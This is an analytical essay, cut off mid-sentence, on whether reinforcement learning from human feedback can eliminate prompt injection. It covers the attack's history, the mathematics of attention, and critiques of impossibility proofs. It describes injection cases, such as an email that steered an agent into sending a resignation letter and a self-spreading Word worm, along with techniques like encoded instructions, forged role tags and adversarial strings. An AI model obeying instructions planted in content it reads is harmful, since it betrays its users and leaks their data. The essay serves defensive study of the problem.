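# Can reinforcement learning from human feedback eliminate prompt injection?

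## What is prompt injection, and what would count as eliminating it?

Prompt injection is an attack on software that relies on a large language model. Text from an untrusted source, such as a web page or an email, makes the model act on instructions that neither its operator nor its user gave. Developers have worked against the attack since it was named in September 2022, in good part by training their models to ignore such instructions. One of their techniques is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method that turned raw text predictors into usable assistants. The attack is now much harder to carry out. Whether training can eliminate it depends partly on how the models work and, more than one might expect, on what "eliminate" means.

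### From a chat to a single string

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens and predicts the next one. A token is a short chunk of text, often a word or part of a word, that the software converts into a number. To produce an answer, the software adds each predicted token to the end of the sequence and runs the model again. The context window is the largest number of tokens the model can take in at once.

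The model has only that sequence and its weights, the numbers set during training, to work from. A chat window shows the person's and the machine's messages in separate bubbles, but the model doesn't receive them that way. *A Theory of Prompt Injection (and why you should study roles)* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) points out that it receives one continuous string, in which the operator's standing instructions, the user's messages, the model's own earlier answers and the text of any web page it has fetched follow one another. If a turn is deleted from the string, the model has no record of it.

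Role tags are reserved tokens that mark where each stretch of the string came from: the system (the operator's instructions), the user, a tool, or the model itself, whose private reasoning usually has its own tag. The provider's software inserts them. If someone types a tag's name into the chat box, the software encodes it as several ordinary tokens instead of the reserved one. The tags also indicate each source's rank in the instruction hierarchy, in which system instructions outrank the user's and tool output has no authority. But a tag is still a token in the same string as everything else, and models have to learn from training what it means.

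This arrangement developed without a plan, and Ye and colleagues describe it as a formatting trick that ended up as security infrastructure. In 2020, GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, might answer a question with another question, since that was a plausible continuation of the text. People worked around this by typing labels such as "User:" and "Assistant:" into their prompts, and ChatGPT turned the labels into proper tags in 2022. The tool tag was added later to hold the results of simple function calls. Agents (models that carry out tasks by using software) now receive everything from the outside world through it.

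### The email assistant

Suppose a user in a contract dispute asks an email assistant to summarise the legal correspondence. The assistant has tools to search the mailbox, open messages and send replies. Its software puts the operator's instructions under the system tag, the user's request under the user tag and the fetched emails under the tool tag. In one of those emails, someone on the other side of the dispute has inserted an instruction for the assistant to send a reply, attaching the letters the user wrote to their own lawyer.

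The attack fails if the assistant only writes the summary and succeeds if it also sends the reply. The user may not find out about the reply until the other side makes its next move. The attacker needed only an email address. Sending replies is one of the assistant's normal tasks, so this reply is a problem only because the instruction to send it came from someone with no right to give it.

A similar case has occurred in testing. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attack on the agent in the company's Atlas browser, discovered by a model OpenAI had trained to find such attacks. That model planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and instead sent a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. OpenAI used the exploit to harden the agent.

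### Where the term came from

On 11 September 2022, Riley Goodside posted some experiments with GPT-3 on Twitter. In one, he asked the model to translate a sentence from English into French, but the sentence was an instruction to ignore the request and print a taunt, which GPT-3 did. Goodside then added a warning that the text might contain instructions meant to trick the model and that it must translate the text anyway, but GPT-3 printed the taunt again.

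In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, published the next day, the programmer Simon Willison (2022) named the attack after SQL injection, an old way of breaking into databases. SQL injection works when a program builds a database command by inserting a visitor's input directly into it. If the visitor types a quotation mark followed by a command, the database takes the quotation mark as the end of the data and runs what comes next, which might delete a whole table. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, in which the program sends the command with a placeholder and supplies the data separately, so the database never treats the data as a command.

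Willison hoped for something similar for language models, with one slot for instructions and another for data. A reader pointed out that OpenAI already offered a model with two such slots, and that text in the data slot could still hijack it. Within the week, Willison wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (2022) that prompt injection, unlike SQL injection, had no known solution. By April 2023, Willison had concluded that the two-slot solution was extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to implement on the models' current architecture.

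In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who signs as David C, argues that the analogy with SQL injection is dangerous because it leads engineers to expect the same kind of fix. A database separates commands from data, whereas a language model, on this account, only predicts the next token. David C prefers to compare prompt injection to an older idea from computer security, the confused deputy, which is a program that someone without its privileges can trick into misusing them. Ordinary confused deputies can be fixed, but David C considers language models "inherently confusable".

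In the earliest examples, the attacker typed directly into the application. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, showed that an attacker could instead use indirect prompt injection, which means placing the text where the model will read it while working for someone else. They found that instructions on a web page, invisible to the person reading it, could steer Microsoft's Bing Chat when it read the page from the browser's sidebar. They also listed other routes, including emails sent to an assistant, code that a programming model would import, and a short injection that makes the model fetch a longer one.

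They warned that an assistant able to both read and send email could spread an injection like a computer worm. Willison reported in July 2026 that Håkon Måløy had built such a worm for Microsoft Word, in which the Copilot assistant copied hidden instructions from one document into the next. The email assistant example above involves indirect injection, as do most of the cases that worry people who deploy agents.

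### Injection is not jailbreaking

A jailbreak is a user's attempt to get a model to break its own rules, for instance by giving out a drug recipe. In a prompt injection, a third party attacks an innocent user. Willison stressed this distinction in a March 2024 post and again in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). In the later piece, Willison argued that developers who confuse the two tend to dismiss injection because they see an embarrassing answer as the model vendor's problem.

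People still use the term "prompt injection" in different ways. Pillar Security, a vendor in this market, notes that OWASP, a non-profit that ranks software risks, and MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems both class jailbreaking as a kind of prompt injection. This makes some sense, since both attacks work through crafted text.

A model's good record against jailbreaks is weak evidence that it resists prompt injection. It can learn to refuse a drug recipe whoever asks for it, but users want email sent, so refusing every request to send email isn't an option. The model has to respond differently to the same sentence depending on where the sentence came from.

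### What RLHF does

After its first stage of training, on a vast amount of text, a language model does little more than continue text plausibly. RLHF starts with this model. People compare two or more answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. Developers train a second network, the reward model, on these preferences so that it gives higher scores to the kind of answer people chose. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Engineers call the language model being trained the policy, and the adjustment of its weights the policy update.

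To use this against injection, developers can include prompts with a planted instruction. In the email example, one answer would summarise the correspondence and the other would send the reply, and the raters would prefer the summary. An automatic check can replace the raters, and in adversarial training another model often writes the attacks. All these variants change the model's weights, and therefore the probability of each possible answer, but not its architecture. Training can make the model very unlikely to send that reply, but it doesn't add separate software to check that the reply isn't sent.

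### Counting successes

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that make the model do what the attacker wanted. If testers plant 100 instructions in the mailbox and three replies go out, the rate is 3%.

That figure means little unless we know where the 100 instructions came from. A static attack comes from a fixed list, written without regard to the defence under test. In an adaptive attack, the attacker studies the defence and revises the attempt until it works or the budget runs out. Success rates can differ enormously between the two. Ye and colleagues cite work in which human testers came close to a 100% success rate against leading models of late 2025, while the same models had near-perfect scores on standard lists of attacks. Newer models do somewhat better, and the leading developers now test mainly with adaptive attacks.

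What counts as one attempt also matters. If each email has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who sends 100 has about a 63% chance of getting at least one through. Real attackers learn from their failures, which raises their chances further. But they also leave traces while they practise, which is why David C advises operators to log failed tool calls.

### Three meanings of "eliminate"

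Security engineers often have in mind a guarantee that follows from a system's design. With parameterised queries, for example, no input can turn data into a command, however many times an attacker tries. Even perfect test results cannot replace such a guarantee. This is why Willison says that catching 95% of attacks, as some products advertise, is "very much a failing grade" in web security. David C thinks it is very possible that language models will never have such a guarantee.

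A weaker standard is that adaptive attackers almost never succeed. This can be tested, and recent results look strong. Willison reports a public challenge in which some 2,000 people sent an email assistant about 6,000 messages, trying to make it leak a secret. The assistant ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and had written rules against acting on instructions in emails. Nobody succeeded. Even if every message had the same chance of working, zero successes would only show with 95% confidence that the chance was below about 1 in 2,000. The messages were also hardly a random sample of what a well-funded specialist would try.

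Results like these are hard to interpret partly because defenses against adversarial attacks are hard to evaluate in general. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) observe that a decade of research made slow progress even on toy problems, such as stopping tiny changes to a picture from fooling an image classifier, and that careless evaluation often held the work back. They argue that language models have made such problems harder both to solve and to evaluate.

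"Eliminate" can also mean bringing the risk low enough for a given use. This is roughly OpenAI's position. It compares prompt injection to scams, says that the problem is unlikely ever to be fully "solved", and aims to reduce the real-world risk. An attack's success rate is only one factor in that risk, because the damage depends on what the assistant can reach. Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the combination of private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way of sending information out. The assistant with the legal correspondence has all three, while one that summarises public newsletters and cannot send anything has only the exposure to untrusted content. David C advises that systems that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

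Much of the dispute over training comes from people using different standards. In July 2026, MIT Technology Review's *A fundamental flaw leaves LLMs strikingly vulnerable to attack* reported that Ye and co-authors believe no amount of training will fully solve the problem. At about the same time, Cat Wu of Anthropic said of the company's coding agent that "we've pretty much mitigated every attack" and that the risks were far lower than with an average human reviewer. These statements need not contradict each other, because Ye's claim is about whether some attack will always remain, while Wu's is about how often attacks work and how that risk compares with using a human reviewer.

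Still, some of the disagreement is real. Ye and colleagues expect skilled attackers to keep finding ways in. That is a prediction about success rates as well as guarantees, and better models could prove it wrong. Florian Tramèr, a security researcher at ETH Zürich, told MIT Technology Review that leading models are now much harder to inject, but that it is unclear whether this will be enough for highly sensitive cases. Willison reached a similar view after the 6,000 failed emails, writing that training does appear to make these attacks much harder, but that a production system in which one success could do irreversible damage was still a bad idea.

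## What in a transformer is said to cause prompt injection?

People who expect that some injections will always get through usually blame the transformer, the network design behind nearly all large language models. They argue that everything the model reads arrives as one sequence, that the same machinery processes all of it, and that no part of that machinery can stop untrusted text from affecting what the model does next. RLHF only changes the numbers inside the machinery, so on this view it can't remove the defect, however well a developer trains the model.

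In *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem* (2025), the security writer Bruce Schneier and the computer scientist Barath Raghavan argue that language models are vulnerable to prompt injection because commands and data travel by the same path and "no mechanism exists to mark token privileges". OODA stands for observe, orient, decide and act, a loop that the US Air Force colonel John Boyd devised to describe how fighter pilots make decisions. An agent goes through a similar loop, but an adversary may have written some of the text it observes, and physics doesn't limit what text can contain as it limits radar returns. Schneier and Raghavan think the problem may be unsolvable in today's models.

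Ariel Fogel, an OWASP contributor who works for Pillar Security, told a London security conference in June 2026 that models have no reliable way to enforce privilege boundaries between the system prompt, the user's request and the content an agent retrieves (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*).

### One table for every token

The model first replaces each token in the sequence with a vector, a list of often several thousand numbers. It looks up the vector in an embedding table, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. Since there is only one table, the word "send" becomes the same vector whether the user typed it or a stranger put it in an email.

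Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, take this shared table as the starting point for a theorem about what defences inside such a model can guarantee. Using the tokenizers of three open models, they also found that between 62% and 82% of the distinct tokens in public collections of system prompts appeared in a sample of 50,000 user messages, so an attacker can write a convincing instruction in ordinary words.

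The shared table does not by itself show that a transformer can't distinguish tokens by provenance. The word "bank" also has one vector, whether the text is about rivers or money, but models rarely confuse the two meanings because later layers determine the right one from the surrounding tokens. Those layers might determine provenance in the same way, so the argument depends on what happens in them.

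### The sum inside an attention layer

Attention moves information from one position in the sequence to another. At every layer, the model keeps a vector, called the hidden state, for each position. To update the state at position *c*, an attention head compares *c* with each position *j* up to and including *c* and turns each comparison into a weight. It then multiplies the state at each of those positions by its weight and by a matrix that is the same for every position, and adds up the results.

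Let *c* be the position from which the model is about to predict its next token. Pant and colleagues split the head's sum in two:

$$\tilde h_c=\sum_j \alpha_{cj}W_V h_j=\sum_{j\in T}\alpha_{cj}W_V h_j+\sum_{j\in U}\alpha_{cj}W_V h_j$$

Here $h_j$ is the state at position *j* from the layer below, $\alpha_{cj}$ is the weight and $W_V$ is the shared matrix. *T* is the set of trusted positions (for the email assistant, the operator's instructions and the user's request), and *U* is the set of untrusted positions (the fetched emails).

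The head adds the two parts, which are vectors of the same length, and the layers above receive only the total. The network computes a single sum over all positions, and only the people analysing it use the labels *T* and *U*.

The model also needs the second part, which carries both the content of the emails and the planted instruction to the output. Pant and colleagues point out that a model whose output positions gave the emails no weight would be immune to injection from them, but it also couldn't summarise them. In any case, the usual formula for the weights, softmax, never produces an exact zero. It raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total, so even a low score yields a small positive weight.

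A transformer processes all tokens by the same procedure, but a single token may receive 99% of the attention while thousands of others share the rest. The slogan "one token, one vote" in *Token Democracy* (Young, 2025) therefore overstates how equal tokens are. Young grants that training can give safety instructions a statistical privilege, though a fragile one. A more defensible claim is that an instruction has only the influence it gains through the learned weights.

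The formal part of Young's paper doesn't add much to this. Young states a theorem that for any safety instruction and any behaviour, some adversarial input makes that behaviour more likely, but supports it with what the paper calls a conjecture, and concedes that the arguments show overriding to be possible, not inevitable. The theorem's inequality also makes an odd comparison, between a model given the adversarial text alone and a model given the safety instruction followed by a harmless request. A model that misbehaves only when the safety instruction is absent would satisfy the inequality, even if no text could override the instruction when it is present.

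### How databases solved their version

Security engineers have dealt with confusion between commands and data before, and they know how to fix it properly. OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* describes a program that looks up an account balance by customer name. If the program inserts the name directly into the database command, a visitor can add a condition that is always true, and the database returns balances the visitor should not see.

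A parameterised query fixes the structure of the command before the name arrives. The database will search a particular table, return a particular column, and compare the name field with a string supplied later. If the visitor tries the same trick, the database treats the whole input as a name and finds no matching customer.

This works because the database has a parser, a program that applies an exact grammar to decide what is a command, and the visitor's input never goes through it. It also works because the database only has to compare the characters in the name, which doesn't require understanding it.

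OWASP notes that a placeholder cannot stand for the name of a table or column, so programmers should choose those names from a fixed list. An older method, called escaping, alters the visitor's input so that the parser will read any quotation marks as ordinary characters. OWASP strongly discourages escaping because it can't guarantee protection in every situation. Putting markers around untrusted text in a prompt is more like escaping than like using a placeholder.

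SQL injection hasn't disappeared either. David C says it peaked around 2010 and is now rare in websites, after a decade of breaches led to better defaults. But the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2024) and the FBI issued an alert after attackers used it against a file-transfer product, affecting thousands of organisations. They complained that manufacturers were still shipping products with the defect, although effective remedies had long been available.

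In such cases, somebody failed to apply a known remedy. Willison (2025) notes that if someone reports a query that he forgot to parameterise, he can correct it and is fully protected again. After a successful injection, a model's developer can train on that attack and others like it, but has no faulty line to correct and no way of knowing that every variant will now fail.

Natural language has no syntax that would let a parser separate instructions from data. "The tenant must reply by Friday" is a fact to include in a summary, but an assistant that handles the tenant's mail could reasonably treat it as a task. Even a perfect grammar of instructions wouldn't help much, because the assistant has to interpret the email, not just store it as a database stores a name. It does so with the same weights that interpret the user's request. This is why David C describes marking the data, or training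 models to put instructions first, as attempts to overlay a distinction on a technology that doesn't inherently make it.

### A toy case with five tokens

Some versions of the argument go further and claim that the model cannot tell instructions from data at all. David C's point that a model only predicts the next token describes the model's output, but it doesn't limit what the model can compute to produce that output. Whether the model can tell instructions from data depends on whether its input contains the information needed to distinguish them and whether attention can use that information.

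Information about where text came from is often available. An email program, for example, can identify which text came from an email. *ASIDE* (2025), which proposes changing the embeddings, assumes that such information is available. Role tags add it to the sequence. Schneier and Raghavan object that attackers can include their own delimiters, and Pant and colleagues also class role tags as forgeable.

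They are right only if the software encodes a typed tag as ordinary tokens, as it should. Willison (2024), in *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens*, reports that many implementations failed to do this, and quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who compared the resulting vulnerability to SQL injection. The comparison is fair, and this particular vulnerability can also be fixed with exact code that runs before the model does.

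Now suppose the software does its job, and consider a sequence of five tokens: a user tag, "summarise", a tool tag, "send" and "letters". One attention head can label each word with its source. Let the head score every position at four times its place in the sequence, plus 20 if the token is a tag. Seen from the last word, "letters", the result is:

| Position | Token | Score | Attention weight |
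|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | user tag | 24 | 0.0003 |
| 2 | "summarise" | 8 | almost 0 |
| 3 | tool tag | 32 | 0.9997 |
| 4 | "send" | 16 | almost 0 |
| 5 | "letters" | 20 | almost 0 |

The bonus makes every tag score higher than every word, and the position term makes the latest tag score higher than earlier ones. Suppose one number in each hidden state is reserved for provenance, and a user tag contributes +1 to it, a tool tag −1 and an ordinary word 0. The head then writes about −0.999 at both "letters" and "send". At "summarise" it writes almost exactly +1, because a model of this kind processes text from left to right and the tool tag comes later. After one layer, each word's hidden state therefore includes a label for its source, which was not in the word's embedding.

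A later head could use the label by subtracting 20 from the score of every position marked −1, which would divide the weight of "send", relative to the trusted words, by nearly 500 million.

The toy head is adapted from a construction in *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (2023), where Liu, Ash and colleagues proved that a two-layer transformer with one head per layer can find the most recent marker of a certain type and retrieve the symbol after it. So a transformer can represent where its text came from.

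Long texts make this harder. Two tags close together in a long text have almost the same position value, so in Liu and colleagues' construction the scores must grow slightly faster than the length of the text. Softmax also gives every token some attention, so if all scores lie between −5 and 5, no single token can get more than half the attention in a text of about 22,000 tokens. If the scores can range from −10 to 10, that length rises to about 485 million tokens, so this limit isn't much of an obstacle by itself.

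A transformer that can represent a rule may still fail to learn it. Liu and colleagues trained small transformers on strings of "write", "read" and "ignore" commands, each paired with a 0 or a 1. After a "read", the model had to reproduce the digit from the latest "write", a task much like remembering the latest role tag. The transformers appeared to master the strings they trained on, but they made scattered, hard-to-predict errors on strings with unusually many or few "ignore" commands. An LSTM, an older recurrent design, made no errors in any of 100 runs, even though it trained on a twentieth as many examples.

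The team compared many remedies for the transformers, including changes that forced attention to be sharper, using more than 10,000 trained models. Training on the rare kinds of string worked best by a wide margin, and 6 of the 25 models trained that way showed no errors.

These networks were tiny by current standards, and nobody chose the strings to make them fail. An attacker would search for the rare failures, which makes them more worrying than their average frequency suggests. But the best remedy for the transformers was better training data with no change to the architecture, which counts against the idea that training is irrelevant.

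### Representing a boundary and enforcing one

The label in the toy case represents a boundary, but the rest of the network doesn't have to act on it. The later head subtracts 20 only because its weights have particular values. Training could produce other values, including ones that work on familiar text but fail on unfamiliar text.

Transformers do contain one boundary that is set in code rather than learned. During training, a language model has to predict each token without seeing the ones that follow. To ensure this, a few lines of code called a causal mask set the attention weight of every later position to exactly zero, whatever the learned matrices contain and however the text is worded.

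The causal mask has a small security benefit. The operator's instructions come first in the sequence, so a later email cannot change the hidden states the model computes for them. The email can only influence later positions, where the model attends to both the email and the instructions.

The standard transformer has no such mask for trust. Pant and colleagues' theorem does not cover designs that enforce a separation, whether by masking attention, using separate encoders or leaving decisions about tool calls to an outside program. A mask that simply hid the emails would again leave the assistant unable to summarise them, so a useful one would have to let the assistant read the emails without treating their contents as instructions.

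Young applies the same distinction to RLHF, which on this account creates preferences and not constraints. The usual training objective shows what that means. It rewards good answers but subtracts a penalty, with strength λ, for drifting away from the model as it was before RLHF. If the training found the ideal solution, the probability of an answer *y* would be

$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\lambda}$$

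where $\pi_0$ is the earlier model's probability and *r* is the reward. Any answer that the earlier model might have given keeps some probability. Suppose that sending the lawyer's letters to the other side earns a reward 10λ lower than just writing the summary. Training then divides the odds of sending them by about 22,000. With a gap of 20λ, it divides them by nearly 500 million, but it never reaches zero.

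Most people would accept odds of one in 500 million, and bugs often make ordinary software less reliable than that. But the formula describes an ideal solution for prompts on which the training could be effective. On a prompt unlike any of those, the real model may be far more likely to give the bad answer, and attackers look for such prompts. Only testing can show how much more likely it is.

Schneier and Raghavan discuss RLHF in one sentence of their 2025 essay, where they write that it adds human preferences without removing the model's biases. The sentences before and after it are about compromises, such as backdoors, that survive from one phase of training to the next. The essay doesn't cover what happens when developers reward a model specifically for resisting injection.

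### Transformers, or any learned model?

If attention were the cause, a network without attention should be safer. Recurrent models process the sequence one token at a time and keep a running state instead of looking back. In Mamba, a recent design of this sort, the core update is

$$h_t=\bar A_t h_{t-1}+\bar B_t x_t$$

where $x_t$ is the new token's vector and $h_t$ the running state. Written out in full, the state is again a sum with one contribution from each token so far, and it splits into a trusted and an untrusted part just as the attention sum does. The factor $\bar A_t$ also depends on the current token, so untrusted text has some say in how much of the earlier instructions survives. Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026), in *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models*, found that recurrent models and hybrids with attention are open to attack too, in some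 tests more than transformers are.

The LSTM's perfect score in the experiment by Liu and colleagues doesn't contradict this. It suggests that a recurrent model may be better at remembering which tag came last, but the model would still have to learn to act on the tag.

Perhaps the cause is that instructions and data reach the model through a single channel. Schneier made a similar argument in 2024, in a passage that Willison quoted, by comparing language models with the old telephone network. Callers could control that network by playing the right tones into the handset, until telephone companies moved the control signals to a separate channel. Schneier wrote that the same separation isn't possible for a language model, because the way its data affects its behaviour is one of its most powerful features.

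Sending instructions and data through a single channel doesn't by itself make a system vulnerable to injection. A parameterised query usually reaches the database over the same connection as its values, and exact code at the other end keeps them apart. Reserved role tags, when the software protects them, label a language model's input about as well. But a database processes those labels with a parser that somebody wrote, while a language model uses a function learned from examples, which must also interpret the untrusted text to be useful. This is true of every kind of language model now in use, not just transformers, so replacing attention would help only if the new design included a barrier that didn't depend on learned weights.

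Schneier and Raghavan have since become less definite about the cause, though not consistently. Their essay *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) calls the problem unsolvable, but the next paragraph says scientists don't know how much of it is inherent in language models and how much comes from deficiencies in training. They also say they don't know whether a model that takes trusted commands and untrusted input through one channel could ever be immune. This uncertainty is easier to defend than the claim that the problem is unsolvable.

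Schneier and Raghavan mainly compare the model with a drive-through worker, who would not hand over the contents of the cash drawer to a customer who asked for them along with a cheeseburger. The worker hears customers and managers through the same ears, and relies on judgement and training to know whom to obey. This usually works, though Schneier and Raghavan recall a caller who posed as a police officer and persuaded restaurant managers to strip-search their employees. They attribute some of the difference between the worker and the model to training choices that make the model overconfident and eager to please, and RLHF can change these traits.

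## Do the impossibility proofs show that training must fail?

Several teams have tried to settle by proof whether any amount of training could make a model immune. Pant and colleagues make the most direct attempt, but their argument supports a weaker conclusion than the one they draw. They conclude that perfect prevention of prompt injection "is impossible within the shared representational pipeline", meaning in any model that runs trusted and untrusted text through the same embeddings and layers. If they are right, RLHF can't eliminate injection in the strict sense, whatever the training data or reward.

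### Semantic-Faithful Control

The theorem is about a property that Pant and colleagues call Semantic-Faithful Control. Let $s\|u$ be a trusted text *s* followed by an untrusted text *u*, and let *Y* be the probabilities that the model then gives to its possible actions. Some of these actions carry authority, such as refusing a request, calling a tool, choosing which policy applies or writing to long-term memory. The symbol $\Pi_{\text{ctrl}}$ picks out the probabilities of those actions. A model has Semantic-Faithful Control if, for every *s*, *u* and *u′*,

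$$u\equiv_{\text{sem}}u'\;\Longrightarrow\;\Pi_{\text{ctrl}}Y(s\,\|\,u)=\Pi_{\text{ctrl}}Y(s\,\|\,u')$$

The sign $\equiv_{\text{sem}}$ means that the two untrusted texts have the same content for the purposes of the task. Pant and colleagues interpret this narrowly: *u* and *u′* may differ only in their encoding. For example, one text might use look-alike characters from another alphabet, be written in base64 (a standard way of writing any data in 64 plain characters), or end with a meaningless string.

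Attackers exploit differences like these. A model might ignore a planted instruction in plain English but obey it in base64. However, a model can have Semantic-Faithful Control and still be vulnerable to injection. For example, an email assistant that obeyed every planted instruction in every encoding would fully satisfy the property.

An assistant can also lack the property and still be immune. Suppose it never obeys a planted instruction, and its user asks it to put the meetings mentioned in the day's emails into a calendar. If it finds a date in plain text but misses the same date in base64, its tool calls depend on the encoding, which violates the definition even without an attack. The definition also requires exactly equal probabilities, so a model fails if it would send the lawyer's letters with a probability of one in a billion for one spelling and two in a billion for another.

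The calendar example suggests that an agent with tools can resist injection without Semantic-Faithful Control, which Pant and colleagues describe as the minimum such an agent needs. If so, their corollary about prompt injection would not follow from their theorem, even if the proof were sound.

### Guessing where a vector came from

The proof begins with provenance. Take a vector from somewhere inside the model and ask an ideal guesser whether it came from trusted or untrusted text, when each is equally likely. The guesser's error rate is

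$$P_e^{*}=\tfrac12\,(1-\mathrm{TV})$$

where TV is the total variation distance between the two distributions of vectors, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. With a distance of 0.98, the best possible guesser is wrong 1% of the time. This is a standard result in statistics, and nobody disputes it. The question is whether the distance in a real model is less than 1.

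The distributions certainly overlap for the vectors in the embedding table, because "send" has the same row whoever wrote it. For the hidden states in later layers, Pant and colleagues assume the overlap without proving it. They argue that a model with complete separation could not process user input in the same space as instructions.

The impossibility proofs don't show that training must fail. The toy attention head described earlier wrote a provenance label into one reserved number of each hidden state and could leave the other numbers unchanged. Trusted and untrusted words then never have the same hidden state, but the model can still read both equally well.

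A more general result also counts against the assumption. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that two different prompts produce different final hidden states with probability one in a standard transformer with smooth components, random initial weights and ordinary training. They also made billions of comparisons on six language models and found no two prompts with the same final hidden state.

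Because of the causal mask, the text up to and including any word counts as a prompt. If the software keeps attackers from forging role tags, the text leading to a word in an email always differs from the text leading to a word in the user's request, because the most recent tag is different. The two kinds of state would then never coincide exactly, so the distance would be 1 and the ideal guesser's error would be zero.

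The ideal guesser can use a difference in the tenth decimal place, but the model's later layers may not. Rounding can also erase such differences. Nikolaou and colleagues name quantization, the storage of numbers at low precision, as an exception to their result, and Pant and colleagues point out that it cannot increase the distance between the distributions. An ideal error rate of zero therefore would not make a model safe, and we could not infer from a rate of 1% how often an attack succeeds.

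Pant and colleagues add a version for whole sequences, in which the attacker chooses untrusted text to look as much like trusted text as possible. The ideal guesser's error is then at least (1 − d)/2, where d is the smallest distance the attacker can achieve between the two kinds of text. They expect d to shrink as the attacker's budget grows, but acknowledge they haven't proved it. The argument also relies on the assumed overlap, as before.

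They did try to support the assumption with measurements. The overlap in vocabulary between system prompts and user messages, mentioned earlier, concerns only the embedding table. For the later layers, they ran 300 texts from each of the two collections through Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, and averaged the hidden states over each text. They then compared the two groups using maximum mean discrepancy, which is zero when two distributions are the same and rises as they diverge.

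| Layer | Discrepancy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.61 |
| 8 | 0.91 |
| 16 | 0.89 |
| 24 | 0.81 |
| 31 | 0.76 |

Pant and colleagues conclude that the model partly separates instructions from user text in its early-to-middle layers but can't sustain the separation up to the output. They also conclude that the two groups overlap substantially at every layer. The measure can't support this second conclusion, because a high score shows that two distributions differ but a lower one doesn't show that they overlap. For example, the odd and even thousandths between 0 and 1 have no member in common, yet they score close to zero because they are finely interleaved.

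Another weakness of the comparison is that system prompts and chat messages differ in subject and style as well as in source. A better test would run the same text under different role tags.

### From "not guaranteed" to "impossible"

The second step, which Pant and colleagues call control-path exposure, is that the contents of the emails enter the calculation that chooses the model's next action. This follows from the attention sum set out earlier, but it doesn't show how much an email can change the decision.

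The third step, the finite-coverage lemma, bears most directly on training. A planted instruction can be encoded in an enormous number of ways, and developers can train on only finitely many of them. Unless the architecture forces the model to treat all the encodings alike, correct behaviour on the ones used in training doesn't guarantee correct behaviour on the rest.

The lemma is correct, but it holds for anything that learns from examples, including spam filters, image classifiers, and ASIDE, the proposed change to the embeddings that Pant and colleagues exempt from their theorem. It applies equally to a model trained on three attacks and one trained on three billion, so we can't use it to judge how much the training achieved.

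Stronger conclusions about unseen attacks need assumptions about the model and the attacks, and with such assumptions the results can favour the defender. *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (2025) studies attacks that append a computed string to a harmful request. It proves, for a simplified kind of transformer, that resisting strings of a given length requires training only on strings whose length grows with the square root of that length. Resisting strings 100 times as long would take training strings about 10 times as long. Experiments on full-size language models showed the same pattern. The result covers only one type of jailbreak, but it proves that finite training can limit the success of attacks that were not in the training data.

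The final theorem combines the three steps. Pant and colleagues state that no mechanism working solely inside the shared pipeline can *guarantee* perfect Semantic-Faithful Control. If that means that training examples alone never certify a model's behaviour on every encoding, the theorem is right. But in the last lines of the proof, they go from arguing that the defence can't guarantee equal treatment of some unseen encoding to concluding that equal treatment "fails" for that encoding. In the corollary, they then declare prevention impossible.

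The lemma doesn't rule out that training might find weights that treat every encoding alike, even though no one could tell this from the training examples. Similarly, a bridge might hold every lorry that will ever cross it, even though a thousand safe crossings can't guarantee this. The lemma also leaves open the possibility that someone could analyse the finished weights and prove that they treat every encoding alike, although that would be very hard for a large model.

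Pant and colleagues also attacked two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, after giving them a system prompt for a financial service with strict rules about what to refuse. They tried five known techniques, including a false claim of administrator authority and a gradual escalation of requests. Both models refused all five times. The attacks did change the wording and length of the answers, and they count this as evidence that untrusted text reaches the relevant computation. They concede that these changes don't violate their definition, since the decision to refuse stayed the same.

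They nevertheless say that the two models have identical internal geometry, and that the experiment therefore confirms that RLHF only patches behaviour on top of an architectural flaw. But they measured the separation between layers only in Llama, and even the vocabulary overlap differed (66% for Llama and 82% for Mistral).

Better evidence that trained models violate Semantic-Faithful Control comes from work that Pant and colleagues cite. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues computed strings of near-gibberish that made several aligned models answer requests they would otherwise have refused. The attack worked on actual models, which shows that training had not prevented such failures by then. Pant and colleagues also cite "abliteration", which removes a model's tendency to refuse by editing its weights, but an attacker who can only send an email can't edit the weights.

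### Bringing back a suppressed behaviour

In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2023) use a theorem to argue that if training makes a behaviour rare without removing it, an attacker can bring it back with a long enough prompt.

They treat the model as a mixture of two sources of text, one badly behaved and one well behaved:

$$P=\alpha P_-+(1-\alpha)P_+$$

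Here α is the share of the bad component before anyone has typed anything. A prompt *s* changes the shares according to Bayes' rule, so that the odds in favour of the bad component become

$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}$$

Every sentence that is more typical of the bad component raises these odds. Wolf and colleagues assume that the two components remain distinguishable however long the text becomes. On average, each sentence drawn from the bad component then multiplies the odds by at least $e^{\beta}$, for some fixed β. Growth of this kind overtakes any starting value of α above zero. To bring the model's expected behaviour within ε of the bad component's worst guaranteed level, on a scale from −1 to +1, it is enough to have a prompt of

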